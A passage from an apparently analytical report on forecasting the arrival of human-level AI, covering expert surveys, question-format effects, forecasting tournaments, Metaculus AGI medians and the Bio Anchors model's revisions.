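Record-keeping can add to the problem. Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The archive recorded Kurzweil's side as a prediction but not Kapor's, because "not by 2029" doesn't name a date. Even careful record-keepers can miss later predictions, because people may not state them. AI Impacts imagines ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of this century. Only the five who expect it before 2050 will mention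 it. The median of all ten dates is around 2050, but the median of the five that reach the archive is in the 2020s.

AI Impacts thinks the effect of publication bias is much smaller in practice. Surveys also ask people who might never have volunteered a date, and they gave medians less than a decade later than public statements did, "at a very rough estimate". Adding this difference to the figure for optimistic experts could count some of the bias twice, because AI Impacts lists the selection of optimists as a cause of publication bias.

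The archive appears to count a 1973 poll of 63 experts as one prediction, with the same weight as one person's remark in a magazine. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a post written on behalf of Sotala, describes the poll, in which the AI researcher Donald Michie asked experts in and around the field when AI would reach the level of an adult human. Nobody said five years, one person said ten years, 16 said 20 years, 20 said 50 years, and 26 said more than 50 years.

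Seventeen of the 63 respondents to Michie's poll expected AI of this kind by 1993 and another 20 by 2023, but nobody had built it by either date. A majority was therefore too early, while the 41% who said more than 50 years were right. Their view seems to be rare among volunteered predictions. The six predictions from before 1980 in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* probably expected AI sooner, as a group, than the later ones did.

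Later evidence makes it look unwise to add years to any date from an expert, though these analyses seem to support doing so. The volunteered predictions in the edited archive had a median in the mid-2030s. Adding two decades to correct for bias would have given the mid-2050s, close to the 2061 that researchers gave in a 2016 survey. By the end of 2024, surveyed researchers had moved to 2042, most of the way back to the uncorrected figure. The volunteered predictions may still prove too early, but the size of the correction was never certain enough to apply mechanically to a lab's forecast.

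### Four surveys with nearly the same questions

AI Impacts and its collaborators ran large surveys of researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, all using the definition of HLMI from the first section. For the first two surveys they contacted researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and they later widened the pool to six publication venues. The table gives the date by which the combined forecast put the chance of HLMI at 50%.

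| Survey | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from a Hungarian financial news site, covers the latest survey, whose results came out in September 2026. It gives 2059 as the 2022 survey's date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), while AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives 2060. The dates are based on answers from only some of the respondents. In 2023, AI Impacts based the HLMI date on 1,714 answers.

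For the December 2024 survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts warns that researchers at frontier companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues it drew its list from. So the survey is weakest on the group whose private knowledge matters most to the argument for lab forecasts. Respondents also hadn't seen any of the models labs released in 2025 and 2026.

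The forecasts changed very little for years and then moved quickly. *Forecasting AI Progress*, by Zhang and colleagues, reports a separate 2019 survey that set a lower bar for machine intelligence and gave a 50% date of 2060. They wrote to all 2,652 authors from two 2018 conferences and analysed 296 forecasts. They got 2058 when they reworked the 2016 data by the same method, and took the similarity as a sign that expert opinion was stable. By 2023, however, the 50% date had moved 13 years earlier.

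The release of ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys probably explains part of the shift. AI Impacts also surveyed a somewhat different population in 2023, because it recruited from six venues instead of two. A group's average can hide changes in its members' views, so Zhang and colleagues contacted the 2016 respondents again and matched 49 people's old and new answers. That group's 50% date had moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people the change wasn't statistically significant. If the change was real, it happened shortly before the profession as a whole moved to much earlier dates.

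Sarma and colleagues note that surveys, forecasting platforms and models based on computing power have all shifted towards earlier dates, and they think this agreement makes the shift more credible. It would be stronger evidence if the methods were more independent, but the people behind them read the same news and often one another's forecasts.

Each recent survey has shown the odd gap between HLMI (every task) and full automation of labor (every occupation). For a 50% chance of full automation, Grace and colleagues report a date of 2164 in the 2022 survey, and Portfolio gives 2098 for the latest one.

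| Survey | Years to HLMI | Years to full automation | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 38 | 142 | 104 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 24 | 93 | 69 | 3.9 |
| December 2024 | 18 | 74 | 56 | 4.1 |

Both dates have moved closer by similar proportions, so the gap between them has almost halved, but full automation is still about four times as far away as HLMI. Whatever makes researchers answer the two questions differently seems to be as strong as before, so the smaller gap probably doesn't mean that they are resolving the inconsistency.

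Part of the LessWrong discussion *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* argues that full automation should come only slightly after HLMI, delayed by costs and legal limits. Such a delay is reasonable for adoption, but the survey asked only about feasibility, so the delay shouldn't apply. According to Portfolio, the researchers behind the latest survey still don't know why the gap between the two forecasts is so large.

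Anyone using these surveys must therefore choose one of the two questions or combine them. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines them and recommends reporting two points from the distribution instead of the median. In its summary, surveyed experts give a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Two dates are harder to remember than a single year such as 2047, but they show the 55-year range of uncertainty.

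### How the format moves the answer

As the first section described, the 2023 survey used two question formats for HLMI. The fixed-years format asks for the chance of HLMI within, for example, 10, 20 and 50 years, and respondents' answers put the 50% point 34 years away. The fixed-probabilities format asks how many years it will take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the answers put the 50% point 17 years away.

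Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in 2019. After they controlled for respondents' backgrounds, questions with fixed probabilities produced timelines 57% shorter, a reduction that would turn 40 years into about 17. Question format was the only factor with a significant effect in that analysis.

To combine answers from both formats, Zhang and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. The curve gives the chance of arrival within any number of years. Its simplest version assumes the same chance every year, so that if the 50% point is *m* years away, the chance of arrival within *t* years is

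1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*).

The chance of HLMI within ten years is 18% with *m* = 34 and 33% with *m* = 17. A government deciding whether to start a slow programme might act on the second figure but not the first, although both describe researchers from the same pool.

The combined forecast also depends on how researchers aggregate the individual curves. If three people put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 10%, 20% and 90%, the mean is 40% and the median is 20%. AI Impacts averaged probabilities in 2016, whereas Zhang and colleagues took the median of the curves' parameters, partly because outliers affect the median less. In their 2019 data, the two methods gave nearly the same date for a 50% chance but different chances for earlier and later years. Gamma curves also approach 100% over time, so they misrepresent anyone who thinks HLMI may never arrive.

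Question format does not explain the recent shift, since AI Impacts used both formats in its surveys. But in 2023 the two formats produced answers 17 years apart, a larger gap than the 13-year change from the previous survey. It would therefore be a mistake to treat a difference between one group's answer to "when will the chance reach 50%?" and another group's answer to "how likely is it by 2040?" as a disagreement about AI.

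The previous sections gave reasons for labs to publish a probability for each of the next few years instead of a median date. If lab staff respond to questions as other researchers do, asking them for yearly probabilities will produce later forecasts than asking them for a date. A lab could ask its staff both ways and publish both results.

### Milestones with nearer dates

Forecasts about particular tasks should be easier to score than forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), because some of the predicted dates come sooner and people can usually agree on whether a machine has done the task. Researchers in these surveys have forecast when AI would write a *New York Times* bestseller, compose a Top 40 song and assemble any LEGO set from its instructions.

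The bestseller question shows how unstable such forecasts can be. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 50% date of 2059, while those surveyed in 2019 gave 2034. Zhang and colleagues suggest that new language models based on transformers, the design behind today's chatbots, may have caused the change. The 2019 respondents also gave earlier dates for the song, the LEGO set and several other milestones.

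These revisions don't prove that the first forecasts were wrong. But if the 2019 researchers were even roughly right about the bestseller, the 2016 researchers' date was much too late. Most experts in Michie's poll made the opposite error and expected human-level AI too early. Applying one standard correction for "overoptimistic AI researchers" to both forecasts would have made the bestseller forecast worse.

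It is also odd that the date for HLMI stayed near 2060 while these milestones moved earlier. Researchers may have thought the main obstacle was something other than writing, such as robotics. They may also have revised their forecasts for tasks where they could see progress without thinking through what that progress meant for their other forecasts. The 13-year shift in 2023 makes the second explanation more plausible, though real surprise at events in 2022 and 2023 would have produced the same shift.

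Counting how many milestones have happened once their median dates pass can catch forecasts that were too early, but it misses most of those that were too late. If AI writes a bestseller in 2028, the 2016 forecast will have been wrong by 31 years, but a reviewer using this method won't check it until 2059.

A better method is to choose one date and include every milestone. Suppose experts gave ten milestones a 60% chance of happening by the end of 2026, another ten a 30% chance and the last ten a 10% chance. They should expect 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 of the 30 to happen. If 16 do, the experts probably underestimated the pace of progress, and if only five do, they probably overestimated it. As with AGI dates, the milestones aren't independent, since one advance in language models can bring several of them forward.

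Yes-or-no scoring also handles near misses badly. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an event that someone thought likely by 7 July 2020 and that happened on 14 July. Scored on the first date, the forecast counts as a failure, although it was only a week off. A full curve avoids this problem because it can be scored at many dates.

One part of the first HLMI survey can now be scored in the same way. In May and June 2016, respondents given the fixed-years format estimated the chance of HLMI within ten years. That period ended in mid-2026, and no machine could do *every* task better and more cheaply than people. A respondent who said 10% therefore gets a Brier score of 0.01, and one who said 50% gets 0.25. This test favours sceptics, as does any test based on a date that passed without AGI.

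### Respondents without records

Even if every milestone were scored, the scores would mostly measure the accuracy of the group's average forecast. AI Impacts pools respondents' answers, asks different people different questions, and surveys a largely new group each time. It gives no extra weight in 2024 to respondents who were right in 2016.

Suppose 20 of 100 respondents gave an 80% chance to something that later happened, and the other 80 gave it a 20% chance. The average forecast was 32%, which has a Brier score of 0.46, while the 20 who said 80% each score 0.04. One question isn't enough to tell whether they were skilled or lucky. But if the same people did well on 30 more questions, only a survey that had kept individual records could give their forecasts more weight next time.

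Because of the same gap, surveys cannot settle whether people with long or short timelines have better judgment. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored individual respondents over a single year and found that those who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

It also leaves open whether people at the labs forecast better than other researchers. Survey organisers could find out without publishing anyone's name by giving each respondent a code, recording whether that person works at a frontier lab, and asking the same people about short-range milestones every year. When Zhang and colleagues wrote again to 352 people, 84 replied, and the team could match and use the answers of only 49. At that rate, an organiser who wanted 200 usable records after three years would need to start with about 1,400 respondents.

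## Forecasting tournaments and prediction platforms

Forecasting tournaments keep a track record for each participant, which large surveys of researchers do not. Organisers decide in advance how they will settle each question, then score participants on the probabilities they gave. Several tournaments since 2021 have included questions about AI, and most forecasters underestimated the test scores AI systems would achieve. It is less clear whether their forecasts for AGI are also too late.

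### The AGI forecasts of the 2022 persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on global risks made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them over four stages. The institute also gave prizes to participants who explained their forecasts well in writing.

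Nobody could score the long-range questions in time to pay participants, so the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other skilled forecasters' answers. This discourages careless answers, but it also rewards forecasters who correctly predict a mistake that everyone else is making.

One question was when a single publicly known system would be able to reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. The tournament's term for this was "advanced AI". Another question was when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists.

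| Median forecast | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| 90% interval for that date | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 75% | 85% | 87% |

Only nine AI experts gave a date for advanced AI, and only five answered the question about Bostrom. Despite discussion during the tournament, the spread of the AI experts' dates for advanced AI grew by 35%, while the spread of the superforecasters' dates shrank by 38%.

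The superforecasters' date of 2060 was also much later than the crowd's on Metaculus. When the tournament closed, the Metaculus median was 2040 for a question with stricter criteria than the tournament's. Stricter criteria should lead to a later date, so the difference in definitions can't explain why the superforecasters' date was later.

Some of their other answers contradict each other. In a follow-up survey without prizes, the superforecasters gave a median 3.8% chance that world economic growth would exceed 15% in at least one year by 2070, but only a 3% chance by 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so some of the 78 respondents must have been inconsistent. About 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, yet 38% agreed that it would arrive within 50 years, or by the end of 2072, and the two extra years can hardly explain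 the difference.

Other skilled forecasters gave much earlier dates. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers charity, reports that in 2023 Samotsvety, a successful forecasting group, put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 28%. The review says that Samotsvety had engaged much more deeply with AI, and that the tournament's superforecasters had already been wrong about how fast the computing power used to train models would grow. But ChatGPT also came out between the two sets of forecasts, and Samotsvety used its own definition of AGI, so expertise may explain only part of the gap.

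### How the near-term questions resolved

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the progress AI made.

| What happened | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam across 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
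| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. One miss on an outcome given a 2.3% chance could be bad luck, but similar misses on three other tests suggest a shared error. The four results aren't independent, though, because better language models helped with all of them.

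Across all 38 questions, however, experts answering in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Climate technology was one area where the experts did worse. Their median forecast was that devices would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, compared with the superforecasters' 0.32 million and the actual figure of 0.01 million. The experts were also further off on the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected it to fall to $3.50 per kilogram, but it stayed at $7.50.

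In both fields, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate for AI, which improved quickly, and less accurate for climate technology, which improved slowly. The AI experts may have done better because they knew more, or because they were optimistic about a field that happened to advance quickly.

Combining forecasts improved accuracy far more than choosing the most accurate group. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, while taking the median of participants' forecasts improved on individual accuracy by about one standard deviation. But the combined forecasts didn't beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, and simple formulas do well on such questions.

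### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

In an earlier contest, forecasters had badly underestimated progress on MATH. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group created the test, commissioned the forecasts in August 2021 from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accuracy. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool. Forecasters gave probability distributions for the best AI score on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

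*AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that forecasters expected the best score on MATH to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%. The forecasters had not expected scores above 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had been surprised that their forecasts were so high.

The record-breaking result came out on the day of the deadline. One day earlier, the best score was still about 7%, and a forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. A forecaster's score can therefore depend heavily on a single date, but the forecast was still poor because it had given almost no probability to a jump of this size at any point in the year.

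Forecasters also underestimated progress on two other capability benchmarks, MMLU (57.1% predicted, about 68% achieved) and a test of recognising actions in video. They somewhat overestimated progress on a fourth benchmark, which measures robustness to images altered to fool AI systems.

Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be on some questions, which may have made forecasters look more confident than they were. To check whether this mattered, Steinhardt paid Samotsvety around $2,500 for a separate forecast made without the limit. That forecast put a score of 50.3% at about the 75th percentile for 2026, but an AI system reached that score in 2022.

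Forecasters did better in the second year. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the best scores by June 2023 were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those on Metaculus had treated both results as fairly likely. But Hypermind's forecasters again underestimated the MMLU score. In July 2022, their median forecast for the following year was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing methods would already give 74.2%.

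Steinhardt ranked Metaculus about equal to himself, followed by the persuasion tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and then Hypermind. The ranking rests on two benchmarks, and he was judging his own forecasts. The tournament hadn't asked about 2023, so he compared its forecasts for 2024 with what Metaculus was then predicting for that year. Still, the later check also found that the AI experts had done better than the superforecasters on these benchmarks.

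Such contests can miss what people inside the labs know. One participant commented on Steinhardt's second review that he had skipped the tournament's MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's result for months before the public did. Another reader replied that forecasting platforms should welcome inside information, and a third said that staff and early testers must keep it secret. If most insiders stay out, a tournament measures how well people forecast from public information, which is one reason it can't replace disclosure by labs.

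### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of lab leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, so reporting only the median leaves out a lot of disagreement among them.

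In spring 2026, the panel forecast when most panelists would agree that AGI existed. The question used the definition from the first section, which requires an affordable commercial system that outperforms highly skilled professionals at non-physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these answers:

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI before 2100 | 80% | 80% |
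| Median date if AGI arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 |

Multiplying the two rows puts the superforecasters' probability of AGI by 2047 at roughly 40%. The experts also gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 on the same condition, or about 20% without that condition.

In 2022, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did, but by 2026 they expected AGI three years earlier than experts did. The definitions and the participants had changed, so the two results are not strictly comparable. But superforecasters who answered LEAP's first survey and answered again nine months later also raised their expectations of AI's effect on society by more than the experts did.

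LEAP has had mixed success with near-term forecasts. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says recent results suggest the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

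A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's score of 33% meant five correct answers. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. With so few problems, GPT-5.2's true success rate on similar ones could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The forecast was too low under the question's rules, which count the best score on any set, but one such result is weak evidence of how far capabilities had advanced.

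AI has also overtaken, or nearly overtaken, the panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon at 80% success. For the end of 2026, the median forecast was 3 hours among the public, 3.4 among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos had already reached 3.1 hours in May.

The experts' forecasts for later years fit poorly with this one. They expected the horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months, a factor of 2.3. Yet their median date for reaching eight hours, only another factor of about 2.4, was 2030. Either they had a reason to expect the trend to slow sharply, or they extrapolated it only for the short-range question. The superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028, which is closer to the pace both groups predicted for 2026.

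Other careful forecasters have had similar trouble. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reviews predictions she made that January. By early March, her forecast for the time horizon at which AI succeeds half the time already looked clearly too low. She also thought AI had disproved her prediction that it wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal, but found the case more ambiguous on a closer look.

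### Metaculus and its record

Metaculus doesn't use a fixed panel. Users can revise their forecasts as news arrives, and the platform scores the forecasts when the question resolves. Its Community Prediction combines users' forecasts and gives recent ones more weight. The platform has also published a Metaculus Prediction, which accounts for forecasters' past accuracy and adjusts for systematic biases.

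Selected forecasters sometimes beat crowds. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes results from May 2026 in which Metaculus's professional forecasters were well ahead of its Community Prediction. But those results don't isolate questions about AI progress, on which Steinhardt had found the Metaculus crowd ahead of the superforecasters.

In May 2023, Metaculus published an analysis of its AI questions after someone claimed that its forecasts were near chance. Its average Brier score on yes-or-no questions was 0.207, better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. A harder comparison would be with someone who knows how often such questions resolve "yes". If 30% of them did, answering 30% every time would score 0.21, almost the same as Metaculus.

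Metaculus says its forecasters did better on questions about dates and quantities. It scored these with the continuous ranked probability score, which applies the idea of the Brier score to every possible threshold. For a forecast that gives probability *F*(*x*) to the outcome being no higher than *x*, the score is

∫ (*F*(*x*) − *H*(*x*))² d*x*,

where *H*(*x*) is 0 below the actual outcome and 1 from there upwards. Lower is better, and a forecast that is a week off loses only slightly more than one that is exactly right. The average was 0.096. On a scale from 0 to 1, someone who treated every value as equally likely would average about 0.17 if outcomes were spread evenly.

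Other checks don't show that Metaculus consistently underestimates AI progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites a July 2021 study of 64 resolved AI questions that found weak, inconclusive evidence of a bias towards *faster* progress. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* found that forecasters were overconfident on one group of questions and surprised in both directions. The large underestimates were mostly on language model benchmarks, which are only some of the AI questions people forecast.

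### How the Metaculus AGI dates moved

Metaculus has two well-known AGI questions. The one on "weakly general AI" sets a lower bar than the one on "general AI", which includes robotics. In early 2020, the median for weakly general AI was around 2051. By the time The Decoder published *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, it had fallen to January 2026. The median for general AI had also fallen, from mid-2057 to October 2031 within about a year.

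The later dates come from Hadshar's figures for 2022, a December 2024 copy of the Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, and the general AI question that Anthony posted.

| Date of forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| December 2024 | May 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | – | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
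| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Between December 2024 and June 2026, the forecast arrival date for weakly general AI slipped by 13 months. Benchmark scores rose quickly over the same period. In 2025, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, went from about 24% to 40.7%.

Part of this shift is to be expected simply because time passed. If forecasters thought the chance of AGI was the same every month and learned nothing new, their median would always be the same distance away, so it would have moved 18 months later in 18 months. Instead, the median went from 29 months away to 24. The forecasters therefore expected a shorter wait for weakly general AI than before, even though the date had moved later.

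Both questions require one system to pass a fixed list of tests, so a new record in mathematics may not help with the tests that remain. Someone must also run the tests and publish the results. AI companies have good commercial reasons to improve at programming but few to master an old Atari game.

Like Metaculus, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and Anthropic's Dario Amodei moved their AGI dates later; *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) finds that they did so between 2025 and 2026. But everyone in its data who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. The Metaculus medians then moved earlier between June and October, by nine months for weakly general AI and by more than two years for general AI.

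On 26 October 2026, according to the question list that includes Anthony's question, the middle half of the forecast distribution for weakly general AI began on 23 September 2026. The crowd was therefore giving a 25% chance to dates that had already passed, although the question was still open. Some users may have thought that an existing system met the criteria and only needed to be tested, while others may not have updated their forecasts. In either case, the median of September 2027 is less precise than it looks.

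### Why low benchmark forecasts don't prove that AGI dates are too late

Someone who underestimates future benchmark scores may also underestimate how close AGI is, but not necessarily. A forecast of AGI's arrival date depends both on how fast scores will rise and on how much work will remain once they are high.

Suppose a forecaster expects AI to master a mathematics benchmark in 2030 and AGI to arrive 15 years later, in 2045. AI masters the benchmark in 2025 instead. If the forecaster still expects AGI 15 years after the benchmark, the new date is 2040. But AI may have mastered the benchmark without much progress on long projects, physical work or learning on the job. The forecaster could then reasonably conclude that the benchmark measured less than it seemed to, and that AGI is still 20 years away. The AGI date would stay at 2045 even though the benchmark forecast was off by five years.

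According to Epoch AI's review of forecasts for 2025, Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades, differ mainly over how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards AGI. Two people who differ in this way could forecast the same benchmark score and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. If many disagreements are of this kind, we would expect people with earlier and later HLMI dates to score about equally well, as the review found.

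The 421 forecasters in that survey were also fairly accurate on benchmarks, unlike most forecasters in the earlier contests. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, against a result of 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills (62% against 82%), and too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software (88% against 80.9%). Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, so they probably expected faster progress than most experts.

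Epoch AI also explains how a benchmark can be narrower than the work it is meant to represent. RE-Bench tests AI on machine-learning research tasks, and the best system in 2025 scored above the human baseline. But its tasks are self-contained and give clear feedback, whereas researchers often work on several things at once in codebases with millions of lines. AI could therefore do very well on RE-Bench while people still have to do much of the research.

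Forecasters' misses on AI benchmarks are still evidence about AGI dates. Someone in 2022 who trusted the persuasion tournament's AI experts and superforecasters equally could have averaged their answers to the Bostrom question and got a 33% chance of AGI by 2050. The AI experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning Olympiad gold and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%, so the gold result favours the experts by about 3.7 to 1. Reweighting the two groups accordingly raises the 33% to about 41%.

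That calculation assumes that the group that was more accurate about the Olympiad is also more likely to be right about AGI, which nobody has shown. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their views on long-term risks. But the Olympiad result surprised both groups, so AGI could also come earlier than either expected. The calculation leaves out that possibility because it only weighs one group's forecast against the other's.

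Evidence from outside benchmarks would be more informative, and some of it also suggests that forecasters underestimated AI progress. In the 2025 survey, the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Customers don't usually pay for benchmark scores, so this is better evidence that AI had become more useful than people expected. But revenue can grow quickly while AI still does only some of the tasks in each job, so it doesn't show how close AI is to doing nearly all of them.

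The persuasion tournament will provide broader tests in 2030, when questions resolve on labour-force participation in rich countries and on the share of the US economy from software and information services. AI experts gave a 9% chance that Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave 1%. If he hasn't, their Brier scores will be 0.008 and 0.0001, both close to perfect, so this question will clearly separate the groups only if he has.

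## Published timeline models and their revisions

Improving a forecast requires knowing which assumption failed, but a tournament score shows only how far off the forecast was. Two AGI forecasts included enough published reasoning for outsiders to check their assumptions. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, usually called Bio Anchors, estimated when developers could afford the computing power to train human-level AI. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with a supporting timeline model and has revised its forecasts several times since.

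### How Bio Anchors reached a date

Cotra forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her report is 169 pages long, and Astral Codex Ten (2022) has a shorter explanation of its method.

Cotra started from an estimate that the human brain does about 10¹⁵ calculations per second, and assumed that an equally capable AI would need ten times as many. In 2020, a Japanese supercomputer was already fast enough to run such a system. Training it would take far more computation, and she estimated the total in six ways.

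| Basis for the estimate | Calculations to train the AI | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network that gets feedback within minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Neural network that gets feedback within hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Neural network that gets feedback within years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| A human childhood | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| The evolution of animals with neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| The information in the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |

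The childhood figure is the brain's 10¹⁵ calculations per second multiplied by the roughly 10⁹ seconds of growing up. The evolution figure is 10¹⁶ seconds multiplied by 10²⁰ animals and 10⁵ calculations per second per animal, assuming nearly all animals are roundworms. The weights add up to 90%.

At 2020 prices, $1 bought about 10¹⁷ calculations, so 10³³ calculations would have cost $10 quadrillion. Cotra expected three trends to make that much computation affordable. Better algorithms would halve the number of calculations needed every two to three years. The price of a calculation would halve every 2.5 years. The largest training budget would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of GDP.

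A simplified version of her calculation uses only the 10³³ estimate and sets both halving times at 2.5 years. After *t* years from 2020,

cost = 10¹⁶ × 2^(−*t*/2.5) × 2^(−*t*/2.5)

budget = 10⁹ × 2^((*t* − 5)/2).

The two are equal after about 20 years, at roughly $170 billion, which gives a date of 2040. Cotra's own forecast was later because she included more demanding estimates and gave each a wide range. She put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

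### One wrong growth rate

The same equations show which inputs matter most.

| Change to the simplified calculation | Resulting date |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Training takes ten times as many calculations | 2042 |
| The price of a calculation halves every 3.5 years | 2042 |
| Algorithms halve the calculations needed every 16 months | 2036 |
| Algorithms cut the calculations needed to a third every year | 2030 |

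Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews Cotra's forecast using a 2025 analysis by John Crox, who compared its inputs with figures from Epoch AI. Cotra was roughly right about spending and the price of computing power. However, she expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%. She also made a smaller mistake by leaving out the lengthening of training runs. A tenfold error about the brain moves the forecast date by about two and a half years, while using the fastest rate of algorithmic progress, which is close to what later data showed, moves it by ten years.

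Crox was checking Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which allowed for AI speeding up AI research and had moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Davidson and Cotra had both expected the combined effect of more computing power and better algorithms to grow 3.6-fold each year. Epoch AI's figures gave 10.7-fold growth, and with them Davidson's model produced a date of 2030.

Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress mainly from a paper by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computing power needed to match an old image classifier halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can improve quickly on a narrow test with a clear score. In the simplified calculation, her adjustment accounts for about four of the ten years. The rest comes from Hernandez and Brown's choice of task. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold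 between easy and hard tasks, and matching an old classifier was an easy one. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input.

All six estimates used the same rates of progress, so one mistake delayed every date. In 2022, Astral Codex Ten expressed unease that four of the six gave dates within 20 years of 2050 despite very different starting points. The shared growth rates probably explain some of that agreement. When the blog changed several of the model's inputs at once, the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. However, one change sped up algorithmic progress while others slowed the fall in prices and cut the spending ceiling, so the effects partly cancelled and the forecast looked more robust than it was.

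Some critics came close to finding the problem early. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model could depend on one or two rough guesses. He thought the important one was the continued fall in the price of computing, and mentioned algorithmic progress almost as an aside. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety group, correctly expected faster algorithmic progress. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for inputs that should have been ranges. Yudkowsky expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. That hasn't happened, but his view that the 2050s were too late now looks more plausible than Cotra's median.

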